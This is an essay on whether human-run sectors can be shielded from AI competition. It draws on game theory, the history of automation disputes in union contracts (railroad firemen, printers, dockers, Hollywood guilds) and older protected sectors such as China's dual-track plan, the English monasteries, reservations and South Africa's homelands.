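A shield that slows a country's growth every year eventually weakens it more than one that lowers its output once. If human-run courts and schools cost an extra 3% of output, the country is 3% poorer than it could be, and the gap need not grow. If a ban on AI in research and engineering slows growth by one percentage point a year, the economy is 18% smaller after 20 years than it would have been, and if it slows growth by five points, 63% smaller. A country could therefore keep many human-run services for a long time, but it could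 not keep AI out of the work that produces growth without falling far behind.

Sectors also differ in whether rivals abroad can reach them at all.

| Sector | How rivals abroad can reach it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | No foreign body can pass a country's laws | Low |
| Courts | Some companies can choose arbitration or a foreign court | Low |
| Schools | Parents can buy AI tuition, but the state can still require attendance | Low to moderate |
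| Research | Discoveries and researchers cross borders | High |
| Shipping | Customers can hire ships from almost any country | High |
| Software | Customers can switch suppliers within days | High |
| Defence | A stronger army can defeat a weaker one | Very high |

The Jones Act of 1920 reserves trade between American ports for ships built in the United States and crewed mostly by Americans. On overseas routes, where foreign ships can compete, American-flagged ships carry less than 2% of the country's trade. The protected domestic fleet has survived, but it has fewer than 100 large ocean-going ships, partly because customers can send freight by rail or road.

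A territorial monopoly protects a sector from foreign rivals and some loss of customers, but not from its own staff. The invented quotations in Neals's decision, for example, came from inside his chambers. A low rating in the table also holds only if the country stays independent, and a country that fell far enough behind in defence could lose its courts and legislature too.

Competitive pressure on a protected sector first shows when a minister defends an exemption by pointing to a rival country. Shared rules, such as a trade bloc's common standards, slow the weakening of the sector because a country that keeps its protections no longer falls behind its partners.

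### Whether competition leaves a choice

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that countries have little choice in the long run, because economic and military competition limits which technologies and ways of organising society can last. A village, firm or country can choose less competitive methods for a while. But over long periods, groups with more effective methods grow richer, win wars and attract imitators, while others adapt or decline. Dafoe's claim concerns large scales and allows plenty of freedom in any one place and time, so a country could keep human judges for fifty years without refuting it.

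Kulveit and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that among competing states "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Competition can have this effect through fear alone, without any actual defeat. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. In two centuries of data, they found that adoption was faster when power was spread among more states. *No True Scotland* argues, by contrast, that societies have more possible technological paths than people tend to assume. However, its examples come from premodern societies, most of which faced weaker competition than modern states do.

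In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that competition would force leaders to give up control, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and governments can regulate the companies. The leaders will also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Milner and Solstad's finding partly supports this view, since leadership in AI is concentrated in the United States and China.

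Game theory makes the argument about repetition precise. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year while both keep a restriction on AI, and 1 a year after both have dropped it. A country that drops it alone gains 5 a year until the other notices and drops it too. In a single year, each does better by dropping the restriction whatever the other does. If they expect to deal with each other indefinitely, keeping it pays when

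w^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Here w is the value a country puts on a gain next year relative to the same gain now, and k is the number of years before the other country notices a breach. The agreement holds if w is at least 0.5 when k is 1, or at least 0.84 when k is 4. An agreement therefore depends on quick detection and on the other country still being able to retaliate later. If a short lead in AI could become permanent, a country might accept any later penalty to get it.

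Arms control is the most relevant precedent. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that treaties reduced the danger of nuclear war because each side could check on the other. One treaty banned a Soviet missile that looked the same from the outside as a permitted one, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement exists for AI systems. Private companies also develop them, and the technology can change while diplomats negotiate. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

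Davidson acknowledges that coordination might fail. One country's AI could verify another's only by inspecting its training data and code, but the other country would have to trust the inspecting AI first. Governments may also refuse good deals with opponents they consider wicked. He still expects coordination among so few leaders to be fairly easy if AI is well aligned. Jan Kulveit replied that a few dozen people don't really control a large state or company, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution.

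The leaders in Davidson's argument would cooperate to avoid losing their own power, but they have much less reason to make concessions to each other so that nurses, clerks and junior lawyers in shielded sectors keep theirs. A few companies develop the most advanced AI, while millions of firms and individuals decide whether to use it, and Mowshowitz thinks coordinating to limit use would be far harder than agreeing to pause development.

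The best evidence for Davidson's view would be an agreement that requires its members to give up something they want. For example, the United States and China might agree to keep people in charge of certain military decisions, accept inspections, and continue to comply even after one of them found a way to gain by cheating. A treaty against something neither wanted to do would be weak evidence. Dafoe's view would gain support if governments that wanted to keep their shields dropped them soon after close rivals did, and if countries with similar voters and professions but weaker rivals kept theirs.

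The order in which sectors lose their human staff would help show whether the cause is foreign competition or pressure at home. If research, software and defence lose their staff while courts and schools keep theirs, foreign competition is probably the main cause, and only agreements between countries could do much about it. If courts and schools lose staff just as fast, the more likely causes are lobbying, tight budgets and overworked staff, which a country can address on its own.

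## Union contracts and strikes that restricted automation, and how long they held

Trade unions have long tried to keep people in work that machines could do more cheaply. The start and end dates of their contracts show how long such protection lasted. Some contracts banned a machine or fixed the size of a crew. Others let employers bring in the machine in return for job guarantees, buyouts or pensions.

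### Contracts that kept the work

Firemen on American diesel locomotives kept their job protection longest. A fireman's main job was to tend a steam engine's fire, which a diesel doesn't have. In 1937, when railroads owned few diesels, they agreed to put a fireman on most of them. The promise became expensive as diesels replaced steam, and by 1959 the railroads were campaigning to end it.

The firemen could stop the country's trains, so the dispute lasted until Congress intervened. Its 1963 law was the first to impose compulsory arbitration to prevent a national rail strike, according to the National Mediation Board's *PEB 177 Report*. From 1964, the arbitrators' award let railroads remove up to 90% of firemen from freight and yard engines. When the award expired, the two sides went back to court. In *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen*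 (1970), a federal judge was still considering how many people a freight train needed.

In 1972 the union and the railroads agreed to train firemen and promote them to engineer (SMART Union, *Mediation Agreement*). About 5,000 firemen's jobs remained in 1985, when a presidential board found that diesel trains could run safely without firemen. It recommended ending the jobs by not replacing firemen who left (Los Angeles Times, *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*).

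New York's newspaper printers worked on Linotype machines, which cast each line of type in hot metal. By the early 1960s, publishers could run these machines from punched tape instead of by hand. The printers struck for 114 days in the winter of 1962–63, and the papers had no other way to publish. Their union then kept most automated typesetting out until 1974. The cost to employers was high, and four of the city's seven main dailies had closed by 1967. The printers were only part of the cause, because the papers were also losing readers and advertisers to television and the move to the suburbs. Still, a rule that reserves work inside a firm stops protecting that work when the firm closes.

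*The Times* of London stopped publishing for almost a year from December 1978, partly because its managers wanted journalists and advertising staff to type directly into computers. The printers refused to give up the typing, and they still did it when the paper reopened. The stoppage cost the owners about £40 million, and in 1981 they sold the paper to Rupert Murdoch. His company secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London, telling the unions it was for a new evening paper. In January 1986 about 5,500 workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them. Members of an electricians' union ran the new plant, and Murdoch's papers kept appearing. The strikers picketed for just over a year before their unions gave up.

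### Contracts that sold it

Since the 1930s, dockers on the US West Coast had built up work rules that limited how much cargo a crane could lift in one load, fixed the size of gangs and made dockers handle some cargo more than once. Harry Bridges, who led their union, the ILWU, expected machines to come anyway and wanted the dockers to be paid for accepting them. In October 1960 the union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which let employers change their methods and use labour-saving devices (full text on the website of ILWU Local 19, a union branch, as *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)*, 1960). In return, employers paid $29 million over five and a half years for earlier retirement and a guaranteed weekly wage, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockers because of the new machines.

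The two sides renewed the agreement in 1966. When it expired in 1971, the dockers struck for 134 days, mainly because containers had reduced the available work much faster than they had expected. In a 1979 passage that Air Freight News quotes, Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, judged that the dockers had suffered only a temporary setback. He had helped negotiate the deal and so was not neutral, but later events mostly support him. The union never gave up its control over who works on the docks, so it could still close the ports.

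West Coast employers have since won the right to automate whole terminals, as their association, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019), pointed out in a letter about a Los Angeles terminal. According to S&P Global, the union had little success in making up for those concessions in the 2023 contract, although it did secure a set number of mechanics at automated terminals. The dockers' pay reflects what employers gave in return for the right to automate. Full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*.

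In July 1974, New York's printers voted 1,009 to 41 for an eleven-year contract that let the *Times* and the *Daily News* automate fully in exchange for job security for 1,785 printers, 810 of them at the *Times* (TIME's *New York Goes Modern*). The *Times* printed its last Linotype issue on 2 July 1978 (History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). The printers still had jobs and wages, but they could no longer stop the paper by withholding their skilled work.

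*The Washington Post* gave its printers a lifetime job guarantee in the same year. About a fifth took a buyout at once, leaving about 800, and the paper made new offers every two or three years (APWU, 2003). If the offers came every two and a half years and a fifth of the remaining printers accepted each one, about 330 would be left after ten years.

Job guarantees usually protect current workers but let the employer leave their posts empty when they retire. Unions accept such deals easily because the members who vote on them lose nothing. The workers whom the employer would have hired later lose out, but they have no vote. A country that protected its teachers or clerks this way would have a large human-run sector that almost disappeared within a generation.

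### Dockers, writers and actors since 2023

The largest recent strike over automation began on 1 October 2024, when dockers closed 36 ports on the US East and Gulf coasts. It lasted three days and ended with an agreement on wages. The two sides settled the automation dispute the following January, six days before a second strike was due. The top hourly wage will rise from $39 to $63 by October 2029, according to the *Master Contract* (2026) published by the employers' group, USMX. The contract covers 24,000 container workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The union represents more than 45,000 dockers, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025).

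The longshoremen's contract with USMX bans fully automated terminals and equipment until 30 September 2030, as the previous contract, from 2018, similarly did. Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports that "fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction". A terminal with a few people in a control room could therefore comply, so the ban does little to stop employers from needing fewer workers. The deal also set out how employers may introduce semi-automated cranes, and Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted Longshoremen USMX Reach Tentative Agreement on All Terms* (2025) describes this as part of a compromise that protects current jobs.

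Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 (DLA Piper, 2023), and the actors struck for 118. The writers' union valued its deal at $233 million a year. The writers' contract restricts AI without banning it. Studios can't treat AI text as a writer's work or force writers to use AI, and they must disclose when material they give writers came from AI.

The writers renewed these terms in 2026 without a strike. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) lists one addition, a requirement that companies notify the union when they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The union's main goal was to rescue its health fund, which was in trouble partly because the industry had shrunk and fewer writers had work. Companies will contribute $280 million in new money. According to the union's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026), its negotiators accepted a four-year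 term instead of the usual three to get the increase.

Under the actors' 2023 contract, studios needed consent each time they used an actor's digital replica, and they could not use replicas to avoid hiring extras (eNCA). The 2026 contract addresses a newer threat, "Synthetics", its term for AI-generated performers who are not copies of anyone. Producers say they don't intend to give a Synthetic a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Before doing so, they must notify the union and bargain, and the union can seek damages through arbitration.

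TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". The union had wanted producers who used Synthetics to pay into a fund what human actors would have earned. The studios refused this "Tilly Tax", named after the AI actress Tilly Norwood, partly because none of them was yet using Synthetics. The union expects a month of bargaining and arbitration to deter most producers, because they have sets and crews to book. Delay may well deter a producer who would save the cost of one actor, but not one who could replace the whole cast and no longer needs the set. The actors had little desire for another fight. A walkout was never likely, and about 19% of eligible members voted on the deal (Dalton, 2026, in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

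Under the actors' 2025 advertising contract, by contrast, an advertiser who generates a performance from an actor's replica owes 1.5 times the normal session fee. The contract is meant to remove any economic advantage from using Synthetics (SAG-AFTRA). This approach could work as long as advertisers still want to hire union actors for other jobs.

Contracts in offices and hospitals mostly regulate how employers introduce AI. Microsoft's ZeniMax game studios agreed to contract terms on AI with their quality testers in 2025. Nearly 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in early 2026, and their settlements included safeguards on AI. *Politico*'s contract with its journalists requires 60 days' notice of new AI tools and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken both rules. None of these employers promised to keep a fixed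 number of workers. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) finds the same emphasis in Hollywood, where the 2026 agreements concentrate on notice, consent and pay.

### How long the restrictions lasted

| Workers | What the agreement did | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US diesel firemen | Kept a fireman in the cab | 1937–1964 | 27 | Arbitration imposed by Congress |
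| West Coast dockers | Kept load limits and gang sizes | 1930s–1961 | About 25 | Union sold the rules |
| New York printers | Kept out most automated typesetting | 1963–1974 | 11 | Union sold the rules |
| London *Times* printers | Kept the typing of copy | 1978–1986 | 7 | Employer moved and dismissed them |
| West Coast dockers | Sold the rules for pensions and guaranteed pay | 1961–1971 | 10.5 | Expired, followed by a strike |
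| New York printers | Sold the work for job security | 1974–1985 | 11 | Contract expired, and the number of printers shrank by attrition |
| East and Gulf Coast dockers | Bans fully automated terminals | 2018–2030 | 8 so far, 12 at expiry | In force |
| Hollywood writers | Limits credit for AI and its compulsory use | 2023–2030 | 3 so far, 6.6 at expiry | In force |
| Hollywood actors | Requires consent for replicas, and since 2026 bargaining over Synthetics | 2023–2030 | 3 so far, 6.6 at expiry | In force |

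The four older restrictions that kept the work lasted 7 to 27 years. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. For example, the London printers had controlled typesetting for generations, but the table counts only from when managers tried to take the typing away from them. The cases are also famous, which probably makes restrictions look more durable than they usually were, since a union that lost at once left no contract to study.

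The older unions also faced machines that improved slowly. The need for a fireman on a diesel locomotive was the same in 1964 as in 1937, and the railroads' gain from removing him grew mainly because they bought more diesels. If the price of a given level of AI performance kept falling by a factor of 13 each year, it would fall by a factor of about 28,000 over the four years of the new Hollywood contracts. Much of a film's cost is unrelated to AI, so the studios' savings would be far smaller, but the studios will probably be much more tempted to automate in 2030 than they are now.

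The railroads agreed to keep firemen on diesels when diesels were rare, and the studios accepted rules on synthetic performers when they weren't using any. Restrictions are easiest to win before the machine is useful and become harder to keep at renewal, when the employer knows what they cost.

### Why a strike works, and when it stops working

An employer who thinks only about money will make concessions up to

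largest concession = loss per day of the strike × days the strikers can hold out

Suppose a strike costs a port operator $10 million a day and the dockers can hold out for 30 days. The operator should be willing to give up as much as $300 million to avoid it. If AI systems can take over 90% of the work after three days, the operator loses $10 million on each of the first three days and $1 million on each of the remaining 27, a total of $57 million. The dockers can then win less than a fifth as much, even if they are just as united and determined.

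Even a small group of strikers is therefore a critical input, like a hospital's electricity, when the employer can't replace them in time. In November 2026, about 250 security guards threatened to strike at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They make up roughly 2% of the ILWU's workforce there, but they guard terminals that handle about 85% of Long Beach's cargo and 33% of Los Angeles's (Schuler, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*, 2026). More than 110 trade associations urged both sides to settle. The employers announced a tentative deal on 21 November, the day the old contract was due to expire (Reuters, *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal*, 2026).

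The guards got most of this leverage from other workers. An employer could hire new guards fairly quickly, but thousands of dockers and clerks might have refused to cross the picket line. At an AI-run terminal nobody would refuse to cross, so the guards would have only the leverage of withholding their own work.

Automation can temporarily strengthen the workers who remain, because a strike by a few people can idle all the machines that depend on them. West Coast dockers each handle far more cargo than dockers did in 1960, which helps to explain how they can earn $243,000 a year. Their remaining tasks are an example of what Restrepo calls bottleneck work. The union loses this advantage once machines can do those tasks too, which may happen soon after its power appears greatest.

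### When the employer can replace the strikers

Murdoch's company had replacements ready before the Wapping strike began. In a letter that later leaked, its lawyers advised that the cheapest time to dismiss the workforce would be during a strike, because strikers could not claim compensation for losing their jobs. The company therefore stood to gain from a strike, which employers usually want to avoid.

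AI could put many employers in that position. American employers have had the right since 1938 to hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay, but they have often struggled to recruit and train enough people in time. During the nurses' strike, New York hospitals reportedly spent more than $100 million on preparations, including temporary staff. An AI system that could do the strikers' work would need no training, cost little to keep in reserve and never join the union. A hospital might buy one mainly as insurance against strikes and then find that it no longer needed the strikers.

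Unions have begun to bargain over the use of AI to replace their members. The actors' 2026 contract forbids producers to use an actor's replica during a strike if that use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work. In 2025, after striking for almost a year, video-game performers won the right to suspend their consent to replicas during a strike. Like a rule against substitute workers, these clauses try to stop employers from using AI to withstand a strike, but they cover only replicas of real performers. A Synthetic is a digital performer that resembles nobody in particular, so no actor can withhold consent to its use, and the strike protection in the actors' contract doesn't mention Synthetics.

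Some strikers would keep their leverage because customers want them in particular. A studio can't replace a film star if the audience came to see her, though it might replace the extras behind her. Others could rely on the law. A court that legally needs a human judge can't sit without one, and the last railroad firemen could appeal to arbitrators and presidential boards. Strikers in these positions would keep their power only as long as customers still prefer them or legislators still protect them.

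A union could also strike before its employer is ready. This would work best against employers that have not yet invested in AI, but it might also persuade them to invest sooner. London's printers won their dispute in 1979, and within seven years there was a plant designed to run without them.

### Turning leverage into law or ownership

Some unions have used a short period of strength to win protection that did not depend on further strikes. In 1916 American rail unions threatened a national strike for an eight-hour day. Congress passed the Adamson Act within days, and it has been in force for 110 years. Because it was a law, the railroads could not undo it at the next round of bargaining, as they tried to do with the firemen's contract. The act exempted only independent lines of up to 100 miles and electric street and interurban railways, so a large railroad did not lose business to its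 main rivals by obeying it.

In 1951, after West German steelworkers and miners voted overwhelmingly to strike, parliament gave employees' representatives half the seats on the supervisory boards of large coal and steel companies. The law is still in force after 75 years, though both industries have shrunk greatly and Germany's last hard-coal mine closed in 2018. The seats do not depend on how many workers a company employs in a given year, but they do require employees to represent, so they would mean little in a firm that AI ran almost alone.

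Since 1960, employers of East Coast dockers have paid a royalty on containers, originally to compensate the dockers for the work that containers eliminated. The contract signed in 2025 still has an article on it. The royalty rises with cargo, not with the number of dockers, so it would bring in money even from a terminal with hardly any staff. But because it is a contract term, the dockers have to be able to defend it each time the contract expires.

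Protection by law can also end, though Britain's National Dock Labour Scheme, which gave registered dockers something close to a job for life from 1947, lasted 42 years, longer than any contract in the table. Over that time the number of registered dockers fell from more than 70,000 to under 10,000, and ports outside the scheme, especially Felixstowe, took much of the container trade. When the government abolished the scheme in 1989, the dockers went on strike and lost within weeks, because by then shippers had other ports to use.

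Sweden's unions tried ownership on a larger scale. In 1984 a Social Democratic government set up funds that used taxes on profits and payrolls to buy company shares on behalf of wage earners. Business owners campaigned against the funds from the start. Their survival depended on the Social Democrats staying in power, and the centre-right government that won the 1991 election dissolved them. The funds lasted about eight years and never held enough shares to control large companies.

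Members may also prefer not to use their leverage to gain ownership or a say in management. The dockworkers who struck in 2024 could have asked for shares in the terminals or seats on their boards. They asked for higher wages and limits on machines, which immediately benefited everyone who voted. A worker near retirement has little reason to give up part of a 62% raise for a stake that will matter mostly after she retires. To protect its members' successors, a union would therefore have to persuade current members to accept less money while they are still hard to replace.

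## Earlier protected sectors beside faster-growing economies

Union contracts protected particular jobs inside firms. Rulers and governments have also kept whole sectors apart from the economy around them, sometimes for centuries. Economists began to study such divided economies in colonies, where plantations grew next to villages that stayed poor.

### Two economies side by side

In 1910 the Dutch economist J. H. Boeke tried to explain why European plantations on Java had not made Javanese farmers richer. He argued that the colony contained two economies, one in which plantation owners worked for profit and one in which villagers worked mainly to meet social needs. Wertheim reports in the encyclopedia article *Economy, Dual* that hardly any scholar still accepts this theory, partly because farmers in western Europe often behaved as Boeke's villagers did. But Boeke's observation that the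 village economy could expand for decades without anyone in it becoming better off has lasted.

In 1963 the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described how Java's villagers, as their population grew, divided land and work into ever smaller shares so that everyone had some livelihood, which he called "shared poverty". In Japan the number of farmers stayed roughly constant while industry grew, and farming and industry helped each other develop. A shielded sector could follow Java's path if it took in everyone who lost work elsewhere. If its workforce doubled from one million to two million on a fixed budget, average pay would fall from $50,000 to $25,000.

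In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, Lewis (1954) modelled the movement of workers from a "subsistence" sector to a "capitalist" one. The capitalist sector uses machinery and hires people for profit. The subsistence sector contains everyone else, including small farmers, street traders and casual labourers. Capitalists usually pay at least 30% more than people can earn in the subsistence sector. They reinvest their profits and hire more people at the same wage until the surplus of workers runs out.

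Lewis concluded from this that plantation owners gain from keeping small farmers poor. Suppose the farmers earn 100 a year, a plantation has to pay its workers 30% more than that, and each worker produces 250. The owner pays 130 and makes 120 per worker. If better seeds raise the farmers' earnings to 150, the plantation has to pay 195, and the owner's profit falls to 55 per worker. Lewis wrote that every imperial power in modern Africa had impoverished the subsistence economy by taking land, demanding forced labour or imposing taxes that drove people to work for wages.

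An AI-run firm that hires almost nobody doesn't benefit when nurses or teachers earn little, so it lacks the reason that employers in Lewis's model have to keep the poorer sector poor. But it also won't draw people out of the human-run sector into better-paid work, which is how the poorer sector eventually gains in that model.

Lewis also described employment that custom protected. In crowded countries, he wrote, it was good form to employ as many people as one could. Rich households kept servants they hardly needed, and offices kept messengers who mostly sat outside the door. In Barbados, 16% of the population worked in domestic service. These people had jobs because dismissing them would have seemed immoral, and Lewis saw little difference between them and dependants. If rich owners of AI firms kept human staff out of decency, those staff would be in a similar position.

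### China's state plan

From the mid-1980s Chinese state factories worked on two tracks. They delivered a quota to the state at a low planned price, received some planned supplies in return, and could sell anything extra at market prices. The government roughly froze the size of the plan and let the market grow around it. In 2000 Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland called this "reform without losers" and gave coal as one example. Planned coal deliveries rose from about 330 million tonnes in 1981 to 430 million in 1989, while coal outside the plan rose from about 290 million to 630 million. The plan's share therefore fell from 53% to 40%.

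Their argument should appeal to supporters of shielded sectors. Everyone who depended on the plan kept what it had given them, so they had little reason to block the market, and other people gained from the growth outside the plan. Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, objects that people with access to planned goods bought them cheaply and resold them at much higher market prices. He attributes much of China's wealth inequality to this trade. A shield that gives hospitals cheap electricity would also tempt them to resell it, and the temptation would grow with the gap between the shielded price and the market price.

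The two tracks lasted less than a decade. According to Naughton's *The Chinese Economy* (2007), planned allocations of steel stayed level for several years, then fell quickly after 1991. By the end of 1993 the government had abolished this kind of planning, which Naughton says disappeared "with barely a whimper". Freezing the plan had made it easy to maintain, but few people still needed it by the time it ended.

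China's state firms outlasted central planning. Until about 1993 they kept adding output and workers while losing share to other firms. But the profits of industrial state firms fell from 15% of GDP in 1978 to under 2% in 1996–97, and the local governments that owned most of the firms saw less and less reason to keep them. From the mid-1990s, employment in public enterprises fell by more than 40%. Millions lost their jobs before the government had finished setting up pension and health insurance schemes to replace what their employers had provided.

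Taxes may help explain the timing. The state had collected much of its revenue from the monopoly profits of its own firms. As competition reduced those profits, government revenue fell from 33.8% of GDP in 1978 to 10.8% in 1995. A tax reform in 1994 introduced a 17% value-added tax on all kinds of firms, and revenue began to recover. Mass layoffs followed within a few years, once the state no longer relied so heavily on its factories for money. Workers had few ways to resist, because China had removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982.

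### The English monasteries

England's monasteries had much older protections. Donors had given them land for ever, and church law protected it, backed by the pope's authority. By the 1530s there were about 800 religious houses. World History Encyclopedia's *Dissolution of the Monasteries* puts their estates at about 20% of cultivated land, while other estimates start at 5% of all the land in England. The monks lived mostly on rents and food from their own farms, so unlike modern hospitals, they didn't depend on a yearly budget or a powerful supplier.

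Henry VIII closed all of England's monasteries in four years. In 1535, after Henry broke with the pope, his chief minister Thomas Cromwell sent assessors to record the income of every house. Parliament dissolved most houses with incomes under £200 a year in 1536. The larger ones surrendered one by one, ending with Waltham Abbey in March 1540. Peyton, an economic historian, calls the dissolution the largest single transfer of wealth in English history since the Norman Conquest.

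The monasteries fell even though they were rich and had some popular support. Encyclopedia.com's *Dissolution of the Monasteries* finds little evidence that ordinary people were hostile to them, and says that their wealth tempted Henry and Cromwell. In October 1536 about 30,000 people in the north of England joined the Pilgrimage of Grace, a rising partly in the monasteries' defence. Henry promised concessions and the rebels went home, but after new unrest a few months later he executed about 200 people.

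The monks had nothing to withhold from Henry VIII except their loyalty. Several from the London Charterhouse refused to accept him as head of the Church, and he had them executed. About thirty abbots sat in the House of Lords, but their seats didn't save the monasteries either.

Selling the land made the decision almost impossible to reverse. When Henry's daughter Mary I restored Catholic worship in the 1550s, the pope's envoy had to let the new owners keep their estates because the landowners in Parliament would not give them up. Later generations may have gained from the change. In *Monks, Gents and Industrialists* (2015), Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer found that parishes where the Dissolution had more impact later had more textile mills and a larger share of people working outside farming. It is disputed whether the Dissolution caused this, but the finding illustrates how shielding a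 sector can leave people outside it worse off.

The monasteries are weak evidence about growth because no economy next to them was growing many times faster, but they are better evidence that an endowment is safe only while the government respects property.

### Reservations and allotment

Many Native American reservations began as land that tribes kept when they signed the rest over to the United States. Legally, the boundaries were agreements between governments, but only the United States had the power to change them. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, officials divided reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it and had to pay tax on it. Many owners sold cheaply or lost their land over unpaid taxes.

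Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Russia's vouchers had a similar result a century later.

Written guarantees didn't protect reservation land. The Kiowa and Comanche had a treaty that forbade the sale of their shared land unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. Congress opened the land to settlers without enough valid signatures, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe by passing a law. Federal agents also controlled much of what people on reservations needed, including rations, leases and the money from their land. In 2009 the government agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over how it had managed that money.

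Congress ended allotment in 1934 and encouraged tribes to set up their own governments. In the 1950s it changed course and began to withdraw recognition from more than 100 tribes. In 1975 it changed course again and let tribes run federally funded schools and clinics themselves. Tribal casinos, which exist largely because states have limited power over gambling on tribal land, took in almost $44 billion in 2024, about 0.15% of American GDP.

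Some rights have proved useful after a very long time. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation, because Congress had never abolished it. Oklahoma could therefore no longer prosecute many crimes there that involved Native Americans, though two years later the court restored some of the state's power. Tribes' water rights have a similarly mixed record. The court has held since 1908 that a reservation comes with a right to water, but in 2023 it ruled that the federal government didn't have to take active steps to secure water for the Navajo Nation.

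Of the four precedents, reservations offer the most hope for a small sector with clear legal rights. Tribes kept a legal identity through decades of almost no economic influence and later used it to recover real powers. But the recovery took generations, restored only a fraction of the land, and depended on judges and legislators who were mostly outsiders.

### Lively cultures and lost skills

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture with the lively but marginal Indigenous cultures of North America. They expect human artists to survive in niche markets or as directors of AI-driven work. Artists might also cater to AI audiences, as they now cater to recommendation algorithms. The comparison is about culture, but the history of land and law makes it both grimmer and more hopeful. Tribes became marginal because governments took their land and sent their children to distant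 boarding schools, not because their art lost a competition. They later regained some power through courts and self-government, which better art alone would not have achieved.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes an unlikely but catastrophic future in which AI leaves most people poor and powerless. He considers the effect of colonialism on indigenous societies the closest precedent. Many of these societies could no longer sustain ways of working and living together that they had practised for thousands of years.

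He thinks competition with AI could destroy skills in a similar way. Suppose an AI system improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85% of them. Fewer students then bother to learn programming, so the next generation is worse at it, and the same system may beat 95% of programmers without having improved. People also learn from skilled colleagues and neighbours, so each loss of skill leads to others.

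Colonial governments confiscated land and children and suppressed religious practices. Competition from AI would do none of this by itself, and people could still teach each other whatever they liked. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much people would lose. But the feedback Carvalho describes in programming can occur without force, and it suggests a use for shielded sectors that depends little on their size. If a country reserved some posts for human doctors, engineers and programmers, students would still have experts to learn from and a reason to learn these skills. This would help only if the people in those posts did the work themselves.

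### South Africa's homelands

Of the four cases, South Africa's reserves come closest to Lewis's model. A 1913 law confined African landownership to about 7% of the country, although Africans made up about two-thirds of the population, and a 1936 law raised the limit to about 13%. Apartheid governments later turned the reserves into ten "homelands". Between 1976 and 1981 they declared four homelands independent, which no other country recognised, and stripped the people assigned to them of South African citizenship. By one well-known estimate, officials forced 3.5 million people to move between 1960 and 1983, many of them into the homelands.

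By law, South Africa's reserves protected African land from white buyers, but they also supplied white employers with low-paid workers. The sociologist Harold Wolpe argued in 1972 that mines could pay a man too little to support a family because his relatives grew food on the reserve. The economist Francis Wilson found that black gold miners earned no more in real terms in 1969 than in 1911. As the land became overcrowded, it fed fewer people, and most homeland governments came to depend on money from the South African government.

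The leaders of South Africa's homelands could sometimes refuse something important. KwaZulu, the homeland with the most people, turned down independence, so millions of Zulus kept their South African citizenship and the plan to turn all Africans into foreigners failed. In March 1994 the president of Bophuthatswana, another homeland, tried to keep it out of South Africa's first democratic election. His civil servants went on strike, partly because they feared for their pay and pensions, and many of the police joined them. The South African government then removed him. All ten homelands ceased to exist on 27 April 1994.

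Black South Africans won political power mainly outside the homelands, through strikes, township protests and support from abroad. In 1987 about 250,000 or more miners struck for three weeks. They lost, but white business leaders could see that the economy depended on workers who had no vote. The miners' leverage came from their jobs in the faster-growing economy. Homeland officials' secure posts in a protected sector gave them much less power over the national government.

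### How the protection ended

| Protected sector | Relative size | Who set the boundary | Who controlled its inputs | How protection ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's state plan | 53% of coal in 1981, 40% in 1989 | Communist Party leaders | Planners, and later state banks | Leaders dropped it after it had lost its importance |
| English monasteries | 5–20% of land, depending on the estimate | Donors and the Church, then the king | Mostly the monks | The king seized them while they were rich |
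| Native American reservations | 138 million acres in 1887, 48 million in 1934 | Treaties, then Congress | Federal agents | Congress broke them up, then partly restored self-government |
| South Africa's homelands | 7–13% of land | A parliament that white voters elected | Mostly Pretoria | Negotiators abolished them with apartheid |

A political decision ended the protection in every case, but the reasons differed. The monasteries and the tribes lost their land because other people wanted it. China's state workers lost their security after their firms stopped making money for the officials who owned them. A shielded sector could be in danger like the monasteries if it holds land and power stations that AI-run firms want, or like the Chinese factories if it depends on subsidies.

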